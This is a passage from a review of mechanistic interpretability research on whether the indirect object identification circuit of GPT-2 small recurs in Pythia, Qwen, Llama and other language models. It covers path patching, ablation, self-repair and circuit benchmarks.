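Xu ran the same kind of test on greater-than, on the city task, and on continuing a sequence such as the days of the week. In Pythia, removing five heads that attend to the start year lowered greater-than accuracy by 69 points. Removing the equivalent heads in OLMo barely changed accuracy, though it narrowed the margin. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads did the most damage on all three tasks, with drops of 6 points on greater-than, 58 on sequences and 38 on cities. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models generally rely on previous-token heads for such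 tasks, but bases this on OLMoE alone.

Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model, including those for IOI, share the same most important group with an effect of comparable size. The city task comes close to a counterexample, since previous-token heads matter most in both OLMo and OLMoE, with losses of 32 and 38 points.

### IOI in English and Chinese

Zhang and colleagues tested recurrence more directly by tracing the circuit step by step and checking what each head does. They translated 15 IOI templates and their names into Chinese with ChatGPT, and native speakers checked the translations. The sentences have nearly the same structure in both languages but share no words.

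Their first model was BLOOM-560M, which was trained on text in many languages. It preferred the right name on 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones. Using 50 prompts in each language, they counted how often each head's contribution to the residual stream exceeded a fixed threshold. The correlation between these frequencies was 0.72 for English and Chinese IOI, and 0.48 for English IOI and an unrelated English task, changing verbs to the past tense. Some heads are therefore active on almost any task, but the two versions of IOI share more than these heads.

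Zhang and colleagues then used path patching on both versions and applied the usual tests for each role. BLOOM used mostly the same heads for each role in both languages, and the roles matched those in GPT-2 small.

BLOOM might share a circuit between languages because it learned them together. To rule out this explanation, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model of the same architecture. The two models had no training text in common, but the researchers again found similar circuits using path patching. In CPM, heads 8.9 and 9.10 copy the IO name. As expected from the original algorithm, ablating S-inhibition head 7.0 made the name movers promote both names instead of mainly the right one.

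CPM's circuit differs from GPT-2 small's in one role. It has no negative name movers, but it has a copy suppression head, 11.2, which uses the output of the duplicate-token heads to lower the score of the repeated name. Head 8.9 in Pythia 160M and head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium also help by lowering that name's score, so this variation on the GPT-2 small circuit appears in three separately trained models.

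This is good evidence that the main roles do not depend on English text or on one training set, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how much of either model's performance the circuits explain. CPM also does the task less well than GPT-2 small. It ranks the right name above the other name on 84.5% of prompts, but gives it as the top answer on only 57.5%. Both CPM and BLOOM-560M are smaller than the models Xu studied, so the two papers could both be right if circuits diverge at larger sizes. The results of Tigges and colleagues on Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B make such divergence less likely, at least within one family.

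The same methods can detect differences between languages. Unlike Chinese verbs, English verbs change form in the past tense. In Qwen2-0.5B, another multilingual model, removing the last few MLPs cut the rate of correct top answers on the past-tense task from 58% to 18% in English, but only from 25% to 24% in Chinese. The heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages.

Later work on grammar suggests that IOI may be a favourable case for finding shared circuits. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the heads that matter for subject–verb agreement across 29 languages and five model families. Pairs of languages that both mark agreement on the verb had much more similar heads than other pairs, but even their heads overlapped only partially. IOI requires the same steps in English and Chinese, so we would expect it to be among the tasks with the most overlap.

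## What is known about Llama models of 7 billion parameters and more?

Researchers know very little about the roles attention heads play in IOI in these models. No published study appears to have traced the IOI circuit head by head in a dense model of 7 billion parameters or more from the Llama family or its close relatives, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. Several groups have found sets of heads or connections that support IOI in Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but they have not determined what role each part plays, such as name mover or S-inhibition head.

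Some of these groups note how little earlier work exists. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, note that IOI has been little studied in Llama-3-8B. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, say they know of no earlier path patching in the larger models they tested. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), no catalogue of circuits exists for Gemma. The comparison of roles in *Input swap graphs* included no model larger than 2.8 billion parameters, and the Llama-like models that Xu studied, OLMo and OLMoE, use only about a billion parameters per token.

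### Path patching in Qwen2.5-7B

Andersen and colleagues came closest to repeating the original analysis. They automated path patching and ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads (28 in each of 28 layers), using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. In each round, a head becomes a receiver for the next round if the size of its effect exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations. The threshold is stricter in early layers.

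The procedure works on GPT-2 small, where the circuit is known. Andersen and colleagues found 15 heads by manual path patching. The automatic search found 14 of these and seven others, and the 21 heads together restored 97% of the logit difference with all other heads set to their activations from the corrupted prompts.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are much less tidy, and the size of the circuit depends on the thresholds:

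| Heads kept, out of 784 | Share of the logit difference restored |
|---|---|
| 121 | 61% |
| 221 | 73% |
| 701 | 86% |

Andersen and colleagues also tried a faster search that first discards heads that look unimportant. The 137 heads it found restored 62% of the logit difference, about as much as the 121-head circuit, but only 54% of the 137 were also in that circuit. Two rather different sets of heads can therefore do the task about equally well, so finding a head in one of them is weak evidence that the intact model uses it.

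The paper does not assign roles to any of the heads, and it suggests future work on whether GPT-2 small's circuits carry over to larger models. Its search already provides much of the material for such a study, because it measures which heads affect which others. Copy scores for the heads that act directly on the logits would show whether those heads are name movers. One could then test whether the heads that feed into them turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. The search left out MLPs, so it could not show whether they help detect the repeated name.

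### A single head that breaks the task

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports an apparently opposite result for the same model. Ablating one head in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-7B reduced the logit difference from 0.79 to 0.08, a loss of 90%. In Pythia 6.9B, the most important head was in layer 16 of 32, and it took three ablations to do 80% of the possible damage.

The two results for Qwen are compatible, because a head can be necessary for the task without being sufficient for it. Venkatesh removed one head and left the rest of the model intact, while Andersen and colleagues corrupted every head outside the circuit.

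The head in layer 0 cannot be a name mover of the usual kind, because only the token embeddings come before it, so no S-inhibition head can influence it. It could be a duplicate-token head, like head 0.1 in GPT-2 small. But Venkatesh found that ablating a single head in layer 0 also destroyed most of the model's ability to complete facts such as "The capital of France is", where no name repeats. This suggests that the ablation damages the model generally rather than removing a part of the IOI algorithm.

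Other Llama-class models have heads whose removal does this kind of damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "universal heads", usually in the first or second layer, in all the Llama models tested and in two Qwen models. With head 1.29 ablated, Llama 3.1 8B gave extremely low probabilities to every option in multiple-choice questions and answered some programming problems with a string of repeated punctuation marks. Nobody has shown that Venkatesh's head is a universal head. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random middle-layer head, which did no harm, but other heads in layer 0 would have been a better comparison.

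The low baseline is another reason for caution. Venkatesh reports a logit difference of only 0.29 for the intact Pythia 160M, whereas Dahiya and Blondin measured 3.79. The cause is unclear, but a gap this large probably comes from differences in the prompts or the scoring. Dahiya and Blondin's test of S2 is better evidence about Pythia 6.9B, though it does not identify any heads.

### Circuits in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

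Haklay and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B for important connections, scoring each connection separately at each token position. Most automatic methods add up a connection's effects over the whole prompt, so they can miss important connections. For example, if a connection raises the logit difference by 2 at one position and lowers it by 2 at another, its total is zero even though it matters at both.

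The study used 500 prompts to find circuits and another 500 to test them, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. It measured how often a circuit and the full model produced the same next token. Circuits that distinguished positions needed far fewer connections to match the model than circuits that did not. This fits the GPT-2 small circuit, where each class of heads works at particular positions, but it is not specific to that algorithm, since the same method also gave smaller circuits on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small.

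To compare prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divided them into labelled spans, either by hand or with the help of another language model. Both methods worked about equally well for GPT-2 small, but the automatic one gave slightly more faithful circuits for Llama-3-8B. They suggest that positions chosen with GPT-2 small in mind may not suit the way Llama does the task, though the difference is too slight to establish this.

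*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits on a common set of tasks and models. It includes IOI in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. Every name in the IOI prompts is a single token in all four models, and the final test uses names and objects absent from the training prompts.

The benchmark uses the same kind of faithfulness score $f$ as Hanna and colleagues, with 0 for a model whose components are all ablated and 1 for the full model. Instead of choosing one circuit, it tests circuits $C_k$ that contain different shares $k$ of the model's connections, from 0.1% upwards, and combines the results in two ways:

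$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk.$$

The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between the circuits and the model, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher the more strongly a circuit favors the right answer, even beyond the point where it favors that answer more strongly than the model does.

| IOI | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
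|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full model | 92% | 99% | 83% | 71% |
| CMD, EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CMD, information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| CMD, random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| CPR, EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |

Llama's low accuracy need not mean that it confuses the two names, because the test lets the model produce any continuation.

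Its CMD of 0.01 is excellent, but the circuits may still be too large to interpret. A method would also score about 0.01 if its circuits recovered none of the model's performance with fewer than 1% of the connections and all of it with more. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 1.6 million connections, if we count them as for GPT-2 small and treat each head as having its own keys and values. One per cent of that is about 16,000, half the total in GPT-2 small.

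A CPR above 1 gives a small clue about the roles of Llama's components. It means that many of the circuits favor the right name more strongly than the full model does, so Llama must contain components that weaken that preference. Negative name movers do this in GPT-2 small, but in Llama the components responsible could equally be other kinds of heads, or MLPs.

The poor result for information flow routes also matters for Llama, because Ferrando and Voita proposed this method for interpreting language models at scale. It requires no ablation or patching. As Mueller and colleagues describe it, the method includes a connection when one component's output closely resembles another's input, on the assumption that the first is writing to the second. On IOI, it clearly beat random circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than random in Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues had to adapt the method to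 their definition of a circuit, so the score may not hold for other uses of it. Still, a map of such routes in a Llama model would need causal tests before it could be treated as an IOI circuit.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark. Three teams submitted circuits, but only one submitted any for IOI in Llama 3.1 8B. That team recalculated the scores on many resamples of the prompts and dropped connections whose effect changed sign. Its method matched the earlier CMD of 0.01 and raised the CPR from 2.08 to 2.39. These circuits are better by the benchmark's standards, but teams did not have to explain what the heads in them do.

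### Why faithful circuits leave the roles open

A circuit in this benchmark is a list of scored connections. It can reproduce Llama's behaviour almost perfectly even if Llama uses a different algorithm from GPT-2 small. For example, if Llama avoided the most recent name, a circuit for that rule could be completely faithful without containing any part that detects repetition.

A component's presence does not establish its role either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found heads that were in all six of its task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, and two of these attended to relevant words regardless of the task. On IOI prompts, such a head might attend to names and look like a name mover, although its function is much broader.

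A second part of the benchmark tests what information a model's activations carry, which is closer to a test of roles. For IOI, it tests for the position and token signals separately. But Mueller and colleagues ran this test only on GPT-2 small, using the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had already found. When they matched each signal to whole heads, the best arrangement assigned position to 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and token to 8.10. They predicted the logit difference more accurately when they matched the signals to directions within the heads' outputs, which suggests that the heads do not divide the signals cleanly. This fits an earlier finding by Merullo and colleagues that a direction in 8.10 controls position.

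Mueller and colleagues invited others to find the corresponding heads in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but Arad and colleagues report that nobody submitted an entry for IOI. Whether Llama 3.1 8B has separate position and token signals is therefore an open question. One could look for these signals without first identifying the S-inhibition heads, by examining the residual stream at END, where those heads would write.

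Knowing the circuit of a smaller Llama model might help find the circuit in a larger one. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tests whether the important components of one model predict those of another, on tasks that include arithmetic and school science questions. The predictions were best between models of similar size in the same family, such as Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and worsened as the gap between models grew. Poor predictions would not show that the roles of heads had changed, because heads with the same role can be in different places in two models.

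### Similar mechanisms on other tasks

Mueller and colleagues did find something like a position signal in Llama 3.1 8B on another task. Each prompt states a fact, such as that a box is brown, and then asks for the colour of the box, giving four options labelled with letters. The hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the right option in the list and then retrieves the letter at that position.

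To test this, they took two prompts with different letters and with the right answer in different places. They then copied only the part of the residual stream that was supposed to encode the answer's place from the other prompt into the original one. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option in the original prompt and the second in the other. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now give the letter of the second option in the original prompt, not the letter that was correct in the other prompt.

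Llama did so in 77% of cases on average across layers, and in 91% at the best layer. A method submitted to the competition raised these figures to 81% and 94%. On real science questions in the same format, the original method reached 74% on average and 84% at the best layer.

This resembles IOI only in that the model represents a place in the prompt separately from the word it will output. The signal points towards the right answer, as the content gatherer heads of Merullo and colleagues do in GPT-2 medium, rather than away from a wrong one. The experiment located the signal in the residual stream but did not identify the heads that write or read it. Arad and colleagues say that flexible methods of this kind can find variables that the model does not use, so the higher scores need further checks.

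Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. According to Venkatesh's summary, the standard techniques for finding circuits still worked, but the meaning of the components they found was only partly clear. In large Llama models too, finding the heads that matter for IOI may be easier than establishing what they do.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used path patching to assign named roles to attention heads in Llama-2 7B, but it studied arithmetic rather than indirect object identification. Each prompt gave four solved sums, all with answers one too high, followed by a new sum to complete in the same way. The analysis found seven previous-token heads, six "function induction" heads and three "consolidation" heads. The circuit was mostly consistent with the one in Gemma-2 9B, although one Llama head,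 16.24, fitted none of the groups.

The pairing of previous-token and induction heads also occurs in the GPT-2 small circuit. In Llama-2, these heads are all in layers 27 to 31 of 32, counting from zero, whereas the previous-token heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit are in layers 2 and 4 of 12. The Llama-2 heads also have a different function, which is to carry over an operation (adding one) from the examples instead of marking a name as a repeat. The analysis shows that path patching can find recognisable roles in a 7B Llama model, but it cannot replace an analysis of IOI.

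At this size too, models from different developers can have attention heads with similar roles. *A Implies B* (2024) studied a logic task in Mistral-7B and sorted the important heads into four families, which locate the relevant rule, move information about it, process facts and make the decision. Gemma-2-9B had heads with very similar attention patterns, but according to the paper it is too early to say how similar the two models' circuits are. The "queried-rule mover heads" collect information about a rule for later heads to use, and a separate family makes the decision. In that respect they are closer to S-inhibition heads than to name movers, despite their name, though nothing suggests that they suppress a wrong answer.

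### Architectural differences that could change the circuit

GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's place in the text to the residual stream, where later heads can read and copy it. Llama models use rotary positions instead. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text, so that the match between a query $q$ at position $i$ and a key $k$ at position $j$ depends on the distance between them:

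$$(R_i q)^\top (R_j k) = q^\top R_{j-i}\, k,$$

where $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$. No ready-made position vector exists for a head to copy, so a pointer to the first "John" would have to come from something the model computes, such as which name stood before "and". This is evidently possible. The Pythia models also use rotary positions, and Tigges and colleagues found a position signal in Pythia 160M.

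Grouped-query attention is a more recent change, which Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 use but Llama-2 7B does not. It saves memory by making several heads share their keys and values. With $h$ heads and $n$ sets of keys and values, as Venkatesh explains, head $i$ computes

$$\text{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}, \qquad r = \frac{h}{n}.$$

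Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 attention heads and 4 sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. Each head has its own queries and output weights, so the seven can still attend to different names and write different outputs. In principle, a name mover and a negative name mover could share keys and values, but nobody has looked for such a pair.

The sharing complicates experiments because ablating one set of values affects seven heads at once. Venkatesh's ablations seem to have worked this way, so the "single head" in Qwen's layer 0 may be a group. Researchers would have to patch each head's output individually to separate the roles within a group. Venkatesh argues that the sharing itself concentrates circuits in fewer heads, but acknowledges that Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in their training.

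Induction heads can form in models that use both rotary positions and grouped-query attention. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* examined all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B, which has both features. Head 15.0 had an induction score of 0.94, and three others with high scores were among the 15 heads that stood out most in the survey. Such models can therefore contain induction heads, which are one building block of the IOI circuit, but the survey did not test whether the models use them for IOI.

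The MLPs differ as well. An MLP in GPT-2 multiplies its input $x$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A gated MLP, as in Llama, computes two versions of the input and multiplies them together element by element:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{in}}\,x\big),$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The multiplication could make it easier to pass on one piece of information only when another is present, for example a name only if something has marked it as a repeat. If so, MLPs might do some of the work of the S-inhibition heads. This is conjecture, and attention heads would still have to bring the information about "John" to END.

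Names that consist of several tokens raise a different problem, which depends on the tokenizer as much as on the model. The benchmark and Venkatesh's experiments avoid it by using only single-token names. If the right answer is "Tristan", which the tokenizer splits into "Tr" and "istan", the model has to produce "Tr" after "gave a drink to". A name mover that attended to the name's final token, "istan", and copied it would give the wrong output.

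Andersen and colleagues tested how models complete a partly written name. Their prompts mention a name such as "Claire" and later stop after "Cl", where the correct continuation is "aire". In Qwen2.5-7B, ten heads restored 68% of the logit difference on this task, far fewer heads than on IOI. Ordinary induction is enough here because the prompt already contains the start of the right name, whereas in IOI the model must first choose the name.

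Llama-2-7B has heads that might select the indirect object when names span several tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token copiers, which tend to attend to the next token to be copied, from concept copiers, which tend to attend to the last token of a whole word or name. The two types overlap somewhat, as head 11.2 is the third-strongest token copier but also attends to the ends of names. A concept copier could in principle read all of "Tristan" from its last token and lead the model to output "Tr" first. If so, a search for name movers in Llama should not rely only on the usual copy score, which tests whether a head reproduces the exact token it attends to.

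## Do roles spread over more heads as models grow?

In larger Pythia models, the number of heads that attend to the names in IOI prompts grows roughly in proportion to the total number of heads. When a role is spread over many heads, it can look absent if a researcher removes those heads one at a time. Spreading may also explain why IOI and Colored Objects shared no top heads in GPT-2 XL.

### Counting the components of a circuit

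Tigges and colleagues counted the heads and MLPs in the smallest circuits they could find that kept 80% of each Pythia model's performance. The counts, averaged over training checkpoints, had a correlation with model size of 0.72 for IOI and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the other three tasks. They take this to mean that more heads share the same roles in larger models, not that heads become more specialised.

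This evidence is weak. It comes from at most six models, and with six points a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. The smallest model, Pythia 70M, has the fewest components but never learns IOI. The averages also include early checkpoints, when none of the models could do the task. Because the count combines MLPs with every kind of head, it doesn't show whether larger models have more name movers, more S-inhibition heads or more of something else.

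The count also depends on the 80% threshold. In an invented example, one model has two heads that each supply 45% of its performance, and another has ten heads that each supply 9%. Both also have ten weak heads that supply 1% each. At a threshold of 80%, the first model needs 2 heads and the second needs 9, more than four times as many. At 95%, the first needs 7 and the second needs 15, about twice as many.

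The number of heads that pass a test also depends on how many heads the model has. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) counted what they call retrieval heads in six Pythia models. On each prompt, a head scores half a point if its strongest attention from END is to the IO name and the model predicts that name, and half a point if its strongest attention from S2 is to S1. Any head that averages at least 0.1 counts. Pythia 410M has 98 such heads (26% of its total) and Pythia 12B has 389 (27%). In the other four models, the share is between 21% and 28%. About a quarter of all heads pass this test, so it is too loose to identify name movers, and it also combines two roles. Still, the results show that a count can quadruple while the share of heads barely changes.

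### Why removing an important head can do almost nothing

A head's direct contribution is what its own output adds to the logit difference. Its ablation effect also includes the way the rest of the model responds when the head is gone. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE,$$

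where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the model's score after the ablation and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct contribution.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a logit difference of 4.0 and that head 20.3 contributes 1.5 of it. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would leave 2.5. But other parts of the model respond:

- A copy suppression head has less of a prediction to suppress. It now subtracts 0.1 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.5.
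- Two later heads that together contributed 0.2 now contribute 0.8, a gain of 0.6.
- The final normalising step divides the residual stream by its overall size. Without the output of head 20.3 that size is 8% smaller, which raises the remaining 3.6 to 3.9.

The logit difference falls by only 0.1, so the self-repair is −0.1 − (−1.5) = 1.4. Ranking heads by ablation effect would put head 20.3 near the bottom, although it supplies more than a third of the logit difference.

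McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model compensated strongly when they removed whole attention layers during factual recall, such as naming the sport an athlete played. For layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so such redundancy does not require dropout, the suggested cause of GPT-2 small's backup heads.

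Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead and measured the effect on ordinary text in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. The rest of the model partly made up for many late heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution. The normalising step alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, a figure they treat as a rough guide. On over 40% of the tokens where head 30.8 of Llama 7B contributes most, one neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution.

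The kind of ablation affects these results. Replacing the output of head 11.2 in Pythia 160M with zeros shrank the residual stream on every token examined, while replacing it with output from unrelated text did so on 91% of tokens. Zero ablation can therefore produce extra repair that involves no backup heads.

### Self-repair on IOI in larger models

Gupta and colleagues measured self-repair on IOI. In each Pythia model, they removed enough retrieval heads to take away about 0.8 of direct contribution, then worked out where the compensation came from. They also found the smallest set of backup heads that accounted for 90% of the remaining heads' helpful responses, leaving out copy suppression heads.

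| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Restored by copy suppression heads | Restored by other heads | Remaining loss | Backup heads (share of all heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 9 (2.3%) |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 | 1 (0.8%) |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 14 (3.6%) |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 19 (1.9%) |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 32 (3.1%) |
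| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 34 (2.4%) |

MLPs and the normalising step account for the rest. A negative loss means the model favoured the right name more strongly after the ablation.

The three smaller models made up for all of the damage, while the three larger ones lost more than half of what the heads had contributed. One reason is that copy suppression heads subtract about 25% of the logit difference in Pythia 410M but only about 5% in Pythia 12B, so the larger model has less suppression to lift. The number of backup heads rises with model size, although their share of all heads shows no clear trend, as with the retrieval heads. Even with more backup heads, the net response of the remaining heads is small in the larger models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of the responses cancel out, but they have not tested this.

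The backup heads still matter in the larger models. When Gupta and colleagues held these heads at their normal outputs, so they could not respond to the damage, the loss grew at every size, by 0.30 in Pythia 12B. In Pythia 1B, holding the single backup head fixed added only 0.10, even though the remaining heads had restored 1.11. The loss reached 0.82 only when they also fixed the copy suppression heads, which suggests that each kind of head can compensate for the other.

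The heads that Gupta and colleagues removed from Pythia 1B contributed 0.8 directly to the logit difference, yet the logit difference rose after their removal. Such a rise is therefore weak evidence that the ablated heads had no role, as Xu's joint ablation in the same model also suggested.

Gupta and colleagues also found self-repair on IOI outside Pythia. When they ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the logit difference, about half of it through backup heads and MLPs. Llama 3.1 8B also compensated for the loss of its retrieval heads. In Meta's OPT models, Gupta and colleagues damaged the heads by storing their weights at low precision. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion, so weaker repair at larger sizes is not unique to Pythia.

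### Do backup heads switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backup heads lie dormant until the main heads are removed. They gradually changed an important component's signal from its normal value through zero to its opposite, and measured the contributions of later components. Those contributions mostly changed linearly, whereas a dormant backup should do little at first and then switch on.

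In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed such a line, and all seven opposed the signal in the intact model. On this account, the apparent backup came from these heads opposing the signal less. On true-or-false questions in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 later components responded in the same gradual way, 52 of them by opposing the signal.

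If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a head that compensates is not necessarily a spare name mover, so finding 34 such heads in Pythia 12B does not establish that all 34 share the role. But three of the ten IOI heads did not fit the line. Rushing and Nanda also report that GPT-2 small's backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text when nothing is ablated, as expected if they share the name movers' role.

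The amount of compensation may also depend on the model family. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer partly cancels the output of the one before it in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Removing a head from a Llama model could therefore weaken a correction that doesn't occur in GPT-2.

### Does concentration follow size or attention design?

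In "Architecture, Not Scale", Venkatesh counted how many ablations it took to do 80% of the possible damage to three abilities, in three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | IOI | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
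| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The facts column uses facts that all three models in a family know. (Elsewhere the paper gives eight ablations, not one, for facts in Qwen2.5 0.5B.)

For IOI, the number of ablations needed to break the task does not rise with model size in either family. This need not contradict Tigges and colleagues, who counted the components needed to carry out the task. The IOI circuit works in sequence, so ablating one essential step can break the task even if many heads share the other roles. Venkatesh also used 20 sentences and scored each head by how much performance fell when that head alone was ablated, which gives backup heads low scores.

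The difference between the families is larger than any effect of size on IOI, and Venkatesh attributes it to grouped-query attention. But if each ablation removed a shared set of values, six ablations in Qwen2.5 7B could affect up to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia 6.9B. Qwen's roles could then appear concentrated partly because ablations were counted instead of the heads they affect. The families also differ in training, so isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models with and without it.

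The middle column has limited bearing on IOI. It measures how well a model continues random sequences, whereas induction heads in the IOI circuit signal which name is repeated. Venkatesh found no measurable ability to continue sequences in Pythia 160M, yet Tigges and colleagues found three induction heads in that model's IOI circuit. The test also doesn't involve choosing between two names, so it cannot show whether S-inhibition is spread over more heads. Induction heads may also differ from name movers in how replaceable they are. Rushing and Nanda mention informally that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction or previous-token heads.

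### Telling an absent role from a redundant one

The best test is to ablate all the heads that could fill a role at the same time and compare the damage with that from ablating matched random sets. In the invented example, ablating head 20.3 alone causes a drop of 0.1, and ablating only the two later heads causes a drop of about 0.2. If nothing else compensates further, ablating all three causes a drop of about 0.9, three times the sum of the separate effects, because the later heads supply 0.8 once head 20.3 is ablated. If the heads had no role in the task, ablating them all would do no more damage than ablating a random set.

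In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

In an unfamiliar model, however, a researcher has to find the backup heads first. Gong and colleagues score each head $u$ by how much its ablation effect grows once the main heads $S$ are gone:

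$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S\ \text{removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S\ \text{intact}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far the model's predictions move. In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. On eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding the heads with the highest scores improved incomplete circuits more than adding random heads did.

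Even ablating the heads together can mislead if copy suppression heads hide the loss, as they seem to in Pythia 1B, so a careful test would also hold those heads at their normal outputs. A large loss shows that the model depends on the group, but copy scores and path patching are needed to show that its members are name movers. If the loss is no larger than from ablating random heads, MLPs or heads outside the group could still be performing the task. Most of the evidence on spreading concerns heads that act directly on the logits, and how far S-inhibition and duplicate-token roles spread in larger models is largely unknown.
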